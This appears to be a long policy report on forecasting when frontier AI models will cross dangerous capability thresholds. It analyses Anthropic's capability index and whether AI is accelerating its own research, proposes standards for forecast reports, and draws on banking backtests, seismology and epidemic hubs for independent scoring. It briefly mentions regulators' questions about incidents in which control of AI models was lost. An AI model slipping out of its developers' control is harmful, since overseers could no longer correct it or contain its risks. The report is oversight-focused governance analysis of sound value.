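Anthropic's breakpoints left two, three or four models on the later line, counting the breakpoint itself. With two models, a ratio of 2 is unsurprising whether or not the rate of progress has changed. The ranges for the two cases stop overlapping only when the later line has six models, the last released ten months after the first. Forcing the lines to meet at the breakpoint helps little, narrowing the top-left range only to −0.5 to 2.7.

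The same noise inflates the policy's baseline. The ten early models contain seven runs of four consecutive models, each run spanning three generations. The fastest of these runs would typically appear about 40% faster than the true rate. Progress would then have to reach about 2.8 times its true earlier speed to count as doubled.

### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow described a test for a break at a date chosen in advance. It fits the data with one line and then with two, and checks whether using two lines reduces the errors by more than chance would. If an analyst picks the date because the data seem to bend there, the test gives too many false alarms. In the invented series, an analyst who allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of the three breakpoints has about a 12% chance of at least one. Repeating these tests for six releases would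 raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 54%.

Later methods, including one that Donald Andrews published in 1993, correct for the search over dates. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every permitted date, takes the largest, and reports a break only if it is unusually large compared with the largest statistics from series without a break. The same idea works for slope ratios. If the speed did not change, the largest of the three ratios in the invented series would exceed about 2.6 only 5% of the time. If the errors were twice as large, as they may be for the AECI, that threshold would be about 4.3.

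Anthropic's highest ratio is well above the lower bar and just reaches the higher one. So the bend in April was probably real, though the ratios are weak evidence of its size. Anthropic also ran a version of the right check. It recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looked like a break at the time, but it published no numbers.

A single jump can also produce a real bend. Suppose the newest model in the invented series lands 10 points above the trend and the underlying speed never changes. Ignoring noise, the three breakpoints then give ratios of 4.3, 2.7 and 2.0, very close to Anthropic's range. Telling a single jump from a lasting doubling in speed requires results from later models. As they come out, the ratio settles at 2 if speed has doubled and stays doubled, but keeps falling towards 1 if there was only a single jump.

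### What the later models showed

The later system cards give scores for each new model and, on the same calculation, for an earlier one.

| System card | New model (95% interval) | Earlier model (95% interval) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos 5: 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Mythos Preview: 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | 2.4 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1: 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Mythos 5: 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 2.5 |

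In June, Anthropic concluded that progress was following the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the jump at Mythos Preview. The company argued that if AI had started to speed up its own development, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old line. By September it was calling the jump "a one-time event".

The central estimates support this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treats 1.5 AECI points as about a month of progress. At that rate, the old trend would have added about 3 points between April and June and 4.5 between June and September. A doubled rate would have added about 6 and 9. The measured gains were slightly below the old trend both times. But if the errors in the scores are independent, the 95% intervals run from about −3 to 8 for the first gain and about −5 to 10 for the second, so neither rules out a doubled rate. Errors that the models share would narrow these intervals,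 while the correction for dropping benchmarks would widen them.

Mythos 5's score also fell by 1.8 points between the June and September cards, because Anthropic updated its set of tests and recalculated the index. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the June figure gives a gain of 0.7 points instead of 2.5. The revision is well within the error bars but larger than a month of progress.

Anthropic's released models may not show how fast it is advancing internally. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. Mowshowitz suspects that the gap understates Model 2's lead, because a model built for internal research may lack the general skills that many of the tests measure. Anthropic also reported signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,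 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

By September, Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports that the threshold had not been met, because models had saturated its most concrete tests and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It also said that its indicators lag, so very recent acceleration would be hard to measure.

### Human or AI research

In April Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated but denied that AI was responsible. It considered the gains "confidently attributable to human research". Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind them, who said that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

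Interviews are useful for tracing a particular idea, but people may overrate their own part in a success. They may also overlook help that saved time on hundreds of small experiments without supplying the main idea. Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff first thought. It acknowledges that following up only the positive claims could bias the result.

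Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the speed of progress, because testing ideas also takes compute, and that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the speed of progress rises as a power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold uplift increases it by about 30%.

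That calculation depends on uncertain survey answers and on the assumed exponent. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected that staff had overestimated the fourfold uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a real eightfold uplift would speed up progress by only about 50% on the same assumptions.

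None of this rules out a later AI-driven acceleration. Mythos Preview came from research done with weaker models. Anthropic opened it to wide internal use on 24 February, so its effect on research could appear only in later models.

Comparing research done with and without the newest model would give better evidence. A company could randomly give some teams access a month later than others and count how many of each group's ideas survive testing at larger scale. This would measure the effect on research output more directly than a survey, though teams share ideas and code, which could blur the difference, and a month is short for research. An outside reviewer could also randomly sample the changes that improved a model and use dated records to trace who proposed, built and tested each one. Random sampling would avoid Anthropic's problem of checking only the impressive claims.

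Either method would also need to account for the other inputs. If compute or headcount also grew faster than before, part of the acceleration would have happened anyway. Comparing the model's scores with those expected from compute alone would help, but only Anthropic has the figures.

### What outsiders concluded

METR's views changed as the models and its access to them changed. After testing Mythos 5, METR described it as "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", but its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic. Mythos 5.1's performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly was consistent with an above-trend increase in some research skills, but the model fell short of experts on work that required more judgement. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training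 for tasks like the contest.

In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the safeguarded public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. These observations date from 23 September. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, drew on much more internal information and produced the estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI.

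METR's estimate conflicts with the flat reading of the AECI, but is the stronger evidence about what was happening by the autumn. It covers activity inside the company, including work on models that outsiders had not seen. The AECI depends on benchmarks, most of which were already too easy for Mythos Preview in April. But METR's range includes values well below 2, so it doesn't establish that the speed of progress had doubled.

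Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was blunter about Anthropic's treatment of the threshold in the Mythos 5.2 system card, heading one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". (Threat model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risks from automated research.)

### What Anthropic could have fixed in advance

Anthropic did set a number for the other route to the threshold. It expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose real engineering problems from the company's past. It could have been equally specific about speed before it measured Mythos Preview:

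- **The baseline.** State the fastest extended rate in AECI points per month, with its interval and the models used to calculate it.
- **The breakpoint.** Use the date on which a new model becomes widely available to the company's researchers, and keep it fixed as later models arrive.
- **The tests.** Keep a fixed set for measuring the trend, add harder tests separately, and publish the old and new scores side by side.
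- **The models.** Include unreleased ones, under code names if necessary.
- **The attribution.** Name the experiments and records that would count as evidence of AI's contribution, and who will judge them.

Anthropic would also have needed two levels of evidence, one for starting to prepare safeguards and a higher one for declaring the threshold met. In the invented series, it took ten months to distinguish a doubled rate from an unchanged one, which is too long to wait before preparing safeguards. The company could, for example, have started preparing when the probability of a doubling passed 10% and declared the threshold met at 50%. Those figures would also have defined "expect", the word on which its November decision depended. The forecast it gave investors is too vague to score later.

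## What a forecast report should contain

A usable report, unlike the forecast that Anthropic gave investors, contains enough detail for an official to act on the forecast now and for an outsider to check it later.

Costa, whose audit found only seven of 62 systems with both compute and time-horizon data, lists six things that a forecaster should report "at minimum":

1. The target. This includes whose models count and exactly what quantity the forecast estimates. If the target refers to human experts, the report should define their expertise, tools and time limit, because an expert working with AI tools in 2028 may be much faster than one without them.
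2. The benchmark and its version, with any known faults and the formula used to convert older scores. Without these, readers can't separate a better model from a change of scale.
3. The exact system, including its scaffold, tools, token budget and method of marking. Costa cites a 2026 study in which the same answers could get different scores when a different AI model marked them.
4. The number of systems with data on both the predictor and the outcome, and how the forecaster handled the rest. A curve based on seven systems can look as smooth as one based on seventy.
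5. The source of each measurement, and whether anyone independent has repeated it.
6. A frozen backtest, with the data and scoring rule fixed in advance. Costa wants it to cover periods after a benchmark or test procedure changed.

These items mostly describe the evidence. Five more make the forecast easier to use and harder to forget:

7. The full probability distribution, including the chance that no model ever crosses the threshold.
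8. A reference forecast, so that readers can see what the forecaster's judgement added to the trend.
9. The method's past scores, with live forecasts listed separately because hindsight can't have improved them.
10. The conditions under which the forecast lapses. OpenAI already does something similar for its safety decisions, documenting "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.
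11. The date of the next update. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a company that says nothing for a year still believes its forecast.

### Dates, probabilities and words

Quantiles give the dates by which a crossing reaches a given probability, such as 10% by October 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 90% by December 2028. Readers can see at a glance how wide the range is. But they may mistake the 10% date for the earliest possible one, so the report should add that there is a one in ten chance of a crossing before then. If there is more than a 10% chance that no model ever crosses the threshold, there is no 90% date.

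Reporting the probability that the threshold will be crossed by a fixed date avoids both problems. An official deciding today on safeguards that take a year to build needs that probability for the next 12 months, and shouldn't have to work it out from the quantiles. A short report can include both the probability and the quantiles.

Words for probability are easy to read but can be misread. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

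The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence community have since attached numbers to their words, but not the same numbers.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
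| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 60% forecast is "likely" on the American scale but only "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure people use it. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting the numerical range beside each word brought them closer to the official meanings. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people in 2019. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time on average without any guide, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the word.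 Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up note made little difference.

A forecast report should use terms like "unlikely" only with the number in the same sentence, because even a reader who knows the scale can be misled about what to do. A 25% chance is "unlikely" on both scales, yet it is five times the 5% at which the company in the earlier example should build its safeguards. The American term "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, a difference that could decide whether preparation is worthwhile.

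### Probability and confidence

Two forecasters can both give a 50% chance that a model will cross a threshold, based on very different evidence. One has a long record of similar cases, half of which ended in a crossing, while the other has almost no evidence. The IPCC reports confidence separately from probability, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high" that reflects the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The US intelligence community's standards forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is improbable or that the evidence is poor.

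Low confidence in a 25% forecast is not a reason to treat it as 5%. If the forecaster has properly accounted for the weak evidence in reaching 25%, better evidence could raise the probability as easily as lower it. Forecasters can make their stated confidence more useful by estimating how far a particular piece of new evidence would move the probability. If test results from a second laboratory could plausibly move it to 10% or 45%, an official can judge whether to pay for those tests before acting.

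### When models disagree

Forecasters often combine several models by averaging their dates, which can produce a range that is unlikely under every model. Suppose one model's 80% interval runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, and another's from the start of 2031 to the start of 2033. Averaging the ends gives an interval from the start of 2029 to the start of 2031. The chance of a crossing in those two years is 10% or less under either model, but it would be reported as 80%.

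Averaging the probabilities for each date avoids this. The combined forecast puts almost 50% probability on a crossing by the start of 2029, little on one between 2029 and 2031, and most of the rest on a later one. The report should still show each model's forecast, its weight and the assumption that separates it from the others, since a reader may have good reason to reject one of the models.

The same problem may soon arise between companies. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, signatories of the EU Code met in a European Commission taskforce and considered combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. If the AI Office received only the combined figure, it would not know whether the companies agreed or whether one of them expected the threshold to be crossed years earlier than the others did.

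### A sample report

The company, institute, test and numbers in this report are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Northgate's best model crosses the cyber threshold by 1 October 2027 (10%), 1 March 2028 (50%) or 1 December 2028 (90%). Chance by 1 December 2027: 25% |
| Target | 50% time horizon of 160 hours on network intrusion exercises, timed on professionals without AI. The Harbour Institute decides |
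| Test | CyberRange 3.1, without two faulty tasks. No scores from older versions |
| System | Command shell and browser, 50 million tokens, one attempt, automatic marking |
| Data | Horizons and release dates for 14 models; the best is 20 hours. Compute known for only five, so not used |
| Sources | Harbour ran every test. A second laboratory repeated three |
| Disagreement | Chance by 1 December 2027: steady trend 20%, accelerating trend 45%, slower compute growth 5%. Weights: 50%, 30%, 20%, by judgement |
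| Reference forecast | Steady trend, doubling every 5 months: median 1 March 2028 |
| Past scores | Backtest: 80% intervals contained six of eight outcomes; average CRPS 0.50 doublings, against 0.60 for the reference. One live forecast, 0.9 doublings too low |
| Confidence | Low. One main testing programme, and no human defenders in the exercises. Full replication could move the 25% to between 10% and 45% |
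| Lapses if | The test changes version, or a model passes 60 hours before the next update |
| Issued | 1 December 2026. Next update: 1 March 2027 |

Northgate could instead have written "expected in 2028". This would agree with its median, but it would hide a chance of about one in three that the crossing comes before 2028 begins. It would also leave readers unable to answer any of these questions:

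| Question | Answer from the full report |
|---|---|
| How likely is a crossing within a year? | 25% |
| Should a company that acts above 5% start on safeguards that take a year to build? | Yes, immediately |
| Who decides whether the forecast came true? | The Harbour Institute, using CyberRange 3.1 |
| Has the method done better than extending the trend? | Slightly. Its average error in the backtest was a sixth lower |
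| Can anyone still rely on the forecast in June 2027? | Only if Northgate renewed it in March |

The full report also includes weaknesses that the short claim would leave out. Eight backtest outcomes are too few to estimate coverage well, and the only live forecast was too low by almost a full doubling, or about five months. A sceptical official could reasonably plan for an earlier date than Northgate's median.

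### What companies disclose

The EU Code requires estimated timelines but does not specify their form. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could present them. Its August version has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current highest risk tier within a given number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The company would also give its justification, underlying assumptions and main sources of uncertainty. Readers would then have most of what they need to act, but to judge the forecast they would also need a reference forecast, past scores and an expiry date.

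The draft also shows why the dates matter. One of its cyber tiers begins when a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Before a company develops a model at that tier, it must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model. The best models may already have passed the eight-hour mark. METR offers the draft as an example, not as its idea of good practice.

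Companies' public documents contain much less. OpenAI describes its highest cyber tier in some detail, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". But it doesn't define "many" or give a date or probability for reaching the tier. It promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. If the framework included a forecast, those promises would lead to regular updates and a public record of revisions.

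xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, lists "forecasting of general trends" among the information it collects when analysing a risk. Its description of that analysis doesn't give the forecasts or explain how they affect its decisions. Either company may have sent the AI Office more than it published.

### Do precise numbers mislead?

Some companies may leave out numbers because they think a figure such as 25% suggests more knowledge than anyone has. The figure in the sample depends on weights that somebody chose by judgement, and a busy reader may remember the figure but forget the weights. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In 2017 Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser reported that national security professionals, especially those who were poor at estimating, became more overconfident when they had to express their estimates as numbers.

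But in the same experiments, numerical estimates made the people who received them less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. In another study, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information. This shows that precision can be useful even when a forecast depends on judgement, though most of the questions had short deadlines and the result may not hold for AI thresholds years away.

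Forecasters can avoid false precision by rounding. The three models in the sample combine to 24.5%, which Northgate reports as 25%. Small probabilities need more care, since rounding 2% to the nearest 5% would turn it into zero.

Vague words also let forecasters avoid learning from their errors. If a forecaster calls a crossing "likely" on the American scale and it happens, the Brier score could be 0.04 or 0.20, depending on whether the word meant 80% or 55%. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster can reply that "likely" never meant certain. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is even vaguer, tracking dangerous capabilities that "could emerge over the short-to-medium term". A crossing in 2027 would fit that description, but a crossing in 2031 or no crossing at all might fit it too.

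## Who should check the forecasts

A company that forecasts when its own models will reach a threshold may gain from giving a late date, because it can then put off safeguards and avoid slowing its training. It may also gain from giving an early date if that impresses investors. Proper scoring rules don't remove either incentive, since they make honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who care about nothing but the score.

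Suppose a company must build €10 million of safeguards if it forecasts a greater than 5% chance that its model will cross a capability threshold within a year. Waiting a year would save it €500,000 in interest. To encourage honesty, the regulator fines the company €1 million times its Brier score. The company privately believes the chance is 30%.

| Company reports | Expected fine | Must it build now? |
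|---|---|---|
| 30% | €210,000 | Yes |
| 5% | €272,500 | No |

Lying adds €62,500 to the expected fine but saves €500,000. The regulator would have to multiply the Brier score by more than €8 million to make lying more expensive than honesty. Under the logarithmic score, at €1 million per point, lying would add about €324,000 to the expected fine, still less than the €500,000 it saves.

Smaller lies are even cheaper, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between the company's belief and its report. If the company believes 6% and reports 5%, its expected fine rises by only €100. The multiplier would have to be €5 billion to outweigh the €500,000, so no realistic fine can deter a company whose belief is just above the trigger.

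A second forecast from someone with no stake in the result would help more than a larger fine. The regulator could require safeguards if either forecast exceeds 5%, so understating the risk would help the company only when the outside forecast was also low. This would cause more false alarms, and outsiders who can't see unreleased models may well underestimate the risk too.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

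A capability forecast can change what a developer does. If a company gives a 60% chance that its next model will cross a threshold, it may cancel the training run, and the forecast will then score badly because the company acted on it. Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on the company finishing the run, and treating it as void otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of weekly catastrophic risk forecasts by a group of AI models, already includes conditional forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

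A forecast that is conditional on a training run going ahead can't be scored if the run is cancelled. Suppose a company makes ten forecasts of 60% and forty of 5%, and cancels the run after every 60% forecast. An evaluator can score only the forty low forecasts, so nobody will learn whether the high ones were accurate.

Developers can also affect whether anyone sees the outcome. A company that gave a 5% chance of a crossing by 30 June could postpone the decisive test until July or stop publishing its results. If the settlement rule voids unresolved questions, the company avoids a bad score. The evaluator should therefore date the crossing by when the company finished the model, according to internal records, and should not let the company void a question by withholding data.

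### Counting a bank's bad days

Banking regulators have dealt with self-interested forecasters for decades. Under the standards of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, a bank can use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. A model that forecasts small losses saves the bank money, so regulators compare the model's forecasts with what happened over the past 250 trading days, about a year.

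Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank's actual loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an "exception", and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 a year. The current rule, in the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, has three zones.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
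| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber (formerly yellow) | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the bank may lose permission to use the model |

If a bank can't produce the forecast or the result for a day, that day counts as an exception. The bank must document and explain every exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from its own model to a standard formula. Countries adopt these standards on their own timetables, and the EU had already delayed the new market-risk rules when the European Central Bank revised its guidance in July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025)).

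The Basel Committee uses three zones because no single cutoff works well. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. A cutoff of ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but a model that produces exceptions five times as often as it should would still pass 19.5% of the time.

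The guidance explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. Amber starts at the smallest number of misses for which an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. Red starts at the equivalent number for 99.99%. For 20 capability forecasts, each with a 90% prediction interval, the zones are as follows.

| Misses out of 20 | Zone | Chance if true coverage is 90% | If it is 75% | If it is 50% |
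|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green | 86.7% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 to 7 | Amber | 13.3% | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| 8 or more | Red | 0.04% | 10.2% | 86.8% |

These figures assume that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of AI forecasts. If four model releases settle five forecasts each, and the five always hit or miss together, a perfectly calibrated company has a 5.2% chance of landing in the red zone instead of 0.04%. A regulator should therefore count misses by release and shouldn't impose heavy penalties automatically.

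Basel's sanctions are easier to adapt than its statistics. Basel raises the multiplier by roughly enough to restore the intended coverage. Likewise, if a company's 90% intervals have contained only 75% of outcomes, a regulator could require it to make its future intervals 1.4 times as wide. If the record is very bad, the regulator could set a default forecast, such as the recent trend with a wide range, and require the company to plan around that instead of its own.

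Basel also discourages banks from exaggerating their possible losses, as well as from understating them, because a bank that exaggerates has to hold more capital. AI rules would have to create a similar incentive. An AI company could avoid exceptions by giving very wide ranges, but if its duties were tied to the early end of the range, widening the range would make them start sooner.

### Earthquakes and epidemics

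Seismologists in the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, founded in 2007, submit the code for their models to a testing centre. The centre runs each model on new data and scores the results with tests chosen in advance, so the seismologists can't adjust a forecast they have come to dislike.

The project grew out of a five-year contest in California, in which participants forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in 7,682 small areas from 2006 to 2010. Ya-Ting Lee and colleagues reported in 2011 that 31 such earthquakes had occurred. Of the 30 smaller ones, 16 could be linked to the largest, of magnitude 7.2. These links matter for one of the standard tests, which compares the total number of earthquakes with the forecast. If a model had predicted 20 independent earthquakes, the chance of 31 or more would have been 1.3%, and the model would have failed the test.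 Counting the 17 linked earthquakes as one event leaves 15, which fits the forecast well. The results of a contest with thousands of areas can therefore depend heavily on one event, as the results for AI forecasts can depend on one model release.

An AI company could deposit the program that turns its data into a forecast of when it will reach a threshold, and an outside centre could run it every quarter. If the data are secret, the program could run on the company's computers while an outsider checks that nobody has changed it. This works for the statistical part of a forecast, but the company would still have to register judgements such as the weight it gives to each growth curve. Seismologists can also check their forecasts against public records of earthquakes, which they can neither cause nor hide, whereas an AI company controls both the event it is forecasting and most of the evidence.

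Epidemic forecasters share more of the work. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a University of Massachusetts team started in April 2020, collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Every group used the same format, giving 23 quantiles for the number of deaths in each state in each of the next four weeks. The hub combined the forecasts into one and compared them all with a baseline in which deaths stayed at their latest level.

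Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 of the hub's models in 2022. A third of them were no more accurate than the baseline. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Forecasts made 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those made one week ahead. The hub's forecasts of case numbers were least accurate when cases were rising or falling quickly, which is when officials most needed them.

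AI developers could adopt the common format immediately. If each company and several outside groups answered the same questions, officials could see which companies expected unusually late dates and which forecasts were more accurate than extending the trend. A system like the Forecasting Research Institute's could supply a cheap outside forecast every week, although it relies on models built by the companies it would be checking. However, the hub received new death counts from every state each week, while AI forecasters would wait months for a few related outcomes. Most of the hub's forecasters also had no stake in the result, unlike AI developers.

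### Checking the method before the outcome

Independent validation depends less on the number of outcomes, because reviewers examine a model's data, assumptions and code before anyone relies on it. The general chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a unit separate from the designers to validate a bank's model at the start and at least once a year. The reviewers must check that the model's assumptions don't underestimate risk. Supervisors or external auditors check the validation, and the bank needs its supervisor's approval before making significant changes to the model.

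The chapter also requires the model used for regulation to share its core design with the one the bank uses to manage its own risks. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from telling the regulator that it expects a capability in 2030 while buying security equipment on the assumption that it will arrive in 2027. A regulator with access to the company's planning documents could compare the two forecasts without waiting for outcomes.

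Bank regulators disagree about how formal the separation has to be. Independent validation is one of five principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which have applied in Britain since May 2024. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. It replaced guidance from 2011 but keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that such criticism depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The 2026 guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI.

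JPMorgan Chase had reviewers, but in January 2012 it still approved a flawed risk model for its Chief Investment Office, which had been exceeding its risk limit. The model cut the unit's forecast loss from about $132 million to $66 million. The bank later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The unit lost about $6 billion that year. A reviewer could have found the error by rerunning the calculation, but the unit wanted the lower number and pressed for quick approval.

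AI companies could start with the same kind of review. The validator would try to reproduce the threshold date, replace the main assumptions one at a time and compare the result with that of a simpler method. This work would fit within the EU Code, which already requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A company could assign the forecast to the risk owner and its validation to the people responsible for assurance. But few people understand both forecasting and frontier AI, and an internal reviewer still depends on the company for a salary. Validation also can't replace scoring, because a sound method can still produce a wrong date.

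### The EU's pooled forecasts

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce for the EU's Code discussed collecting anonymised forecasts from providers once or twice a year and pooling them. It isn't clear whether the AI Office will go ahead. The plan doesn't appear in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of the 17 July meeting, or in the AI Office's autumn announcements about outside evaluators.

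Anonymity could make providers more honest. A provider that expects to cross a threshold next year may fear bad publicity, closer inspection or a reaction from investors, and would have less reason to hide its forecast if nobody could trace it to the company. But without names, the AI Office can't reward a good record, correct a bad one or ask a provider to explain its forecast.

Providers' forecasts may not stay anonymous. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone, but that chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. If seven of them submitted forecasts, and six gave a 5% chance of crossing a threshold within a year while one gave 60%, competitors could probably guess who gave the 60%.

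Pooling forecasts can also produce the wrong estimate. Under the Code, each provider forecasts for its own models, while governments often need to know when the first model from any company will cross a threshold. If seven providers each have a 10% chance of crossing, the average is 10%, but the chance that at least one crosses is 52% if their outcomes are independent and 10% if they are as closely linked as possible. An official would need each provider's forecast and an estimate of how correlated their outcomes are.

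A pooled forecast could weaken each provider's duties. The Code lets providers draw on joint forecasts, so each could submit the pooled date and nobody would be responsible for it. According to CADE, participants at the July meeting discussed clauses that let a provider advance its models in response to competitors that may be deploying unsafe systems. A provider could cite a pooled forecast of rapid progress to justify using such a clause, although the AI Office wants to reserve these clauses for exceptional cases.

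Permanent code names would preserve some accountability. An independent body would know which company was behind each code name, score its forecasts over several years and publish the results under that name. The AI Office would learn a company's identity if its record became bad enough. The public would see the individual distributions as well as the pooled one.

### A minimum arrangement

A workable system needs five parts.

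1. **Advance registration.** The company files its forecast and settlement rule before a major training run, along with any different dates it uses for internal planning. To protect secrets, it can publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. If anyone later changes a word, the code no longer matches.
2. **An independent scorer.** The company must not be able to choose the scorer, end its funding or edit its findings. The organisation that runs the capability tests should not also score the forecasts, because it might overlook errors in its own tests.
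3. **Access to private results.** The scorer sees test scores for unreleased models, the dates on which training finished, the effort spent on elicitation and any tests that the company abandoned.
4. **Publication of misses.** Once a year, the scorer publishes every settled forecast with its outcome, including the successes. It can delay dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but must state what it has left out and whether that affects the conclusion.
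5. **Consequences for repeated failure.** The company explains its first misses. If they continue, it has to widen its intervals, test more often and start its safeguards earlier. A very poor record means using the regulator's default forecast until its own improves.

If a company withholds a result, the scorer should count it as a miss, as the Basel rules do. Tests that turn out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did, need an exception, or companies would have to keep using them. The company could apply to withdraw a test before it knows the new model's score, and the scorer would decide.

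Several bodies in Europe could score the forecasts. The AI Office can demand information and act on the results, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's safety chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a panel of experts appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026. The panel has already contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which control of models was lost. It could settle disputed cases, but its part-time advisers may not have time to score every forecast.

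Outside evaluators could do the routine work. The AI Office is developing a system for rating their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should grade these evaluators, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings. People who score forecasts need answers to the same questions. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may grow sympathetic to it, so the workshop may consider rotating them.

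The direct cost would be modest. Ten staff at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, or less than €190,000 for each of eight providers. Developers would probably object more to giving the scorer access. Information about unreleased models could leak, and each additional person with access makes theft slightly easier. The scorer could reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and taking away only scores and dates.

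Lawyers may advise companies against writing forecasts down. If a company records a 10% chance of a dangerous ability and someone is later harmed, a claimant could use the forecast to argue that the company knew of the danger. Legislators could prevent courts from treating an honestly registered forecast as proof of fault, while leaving the company liable for how it handled the risk. This would make it safer for companies to record honest forecasts, but it would also take evidence away from victims.

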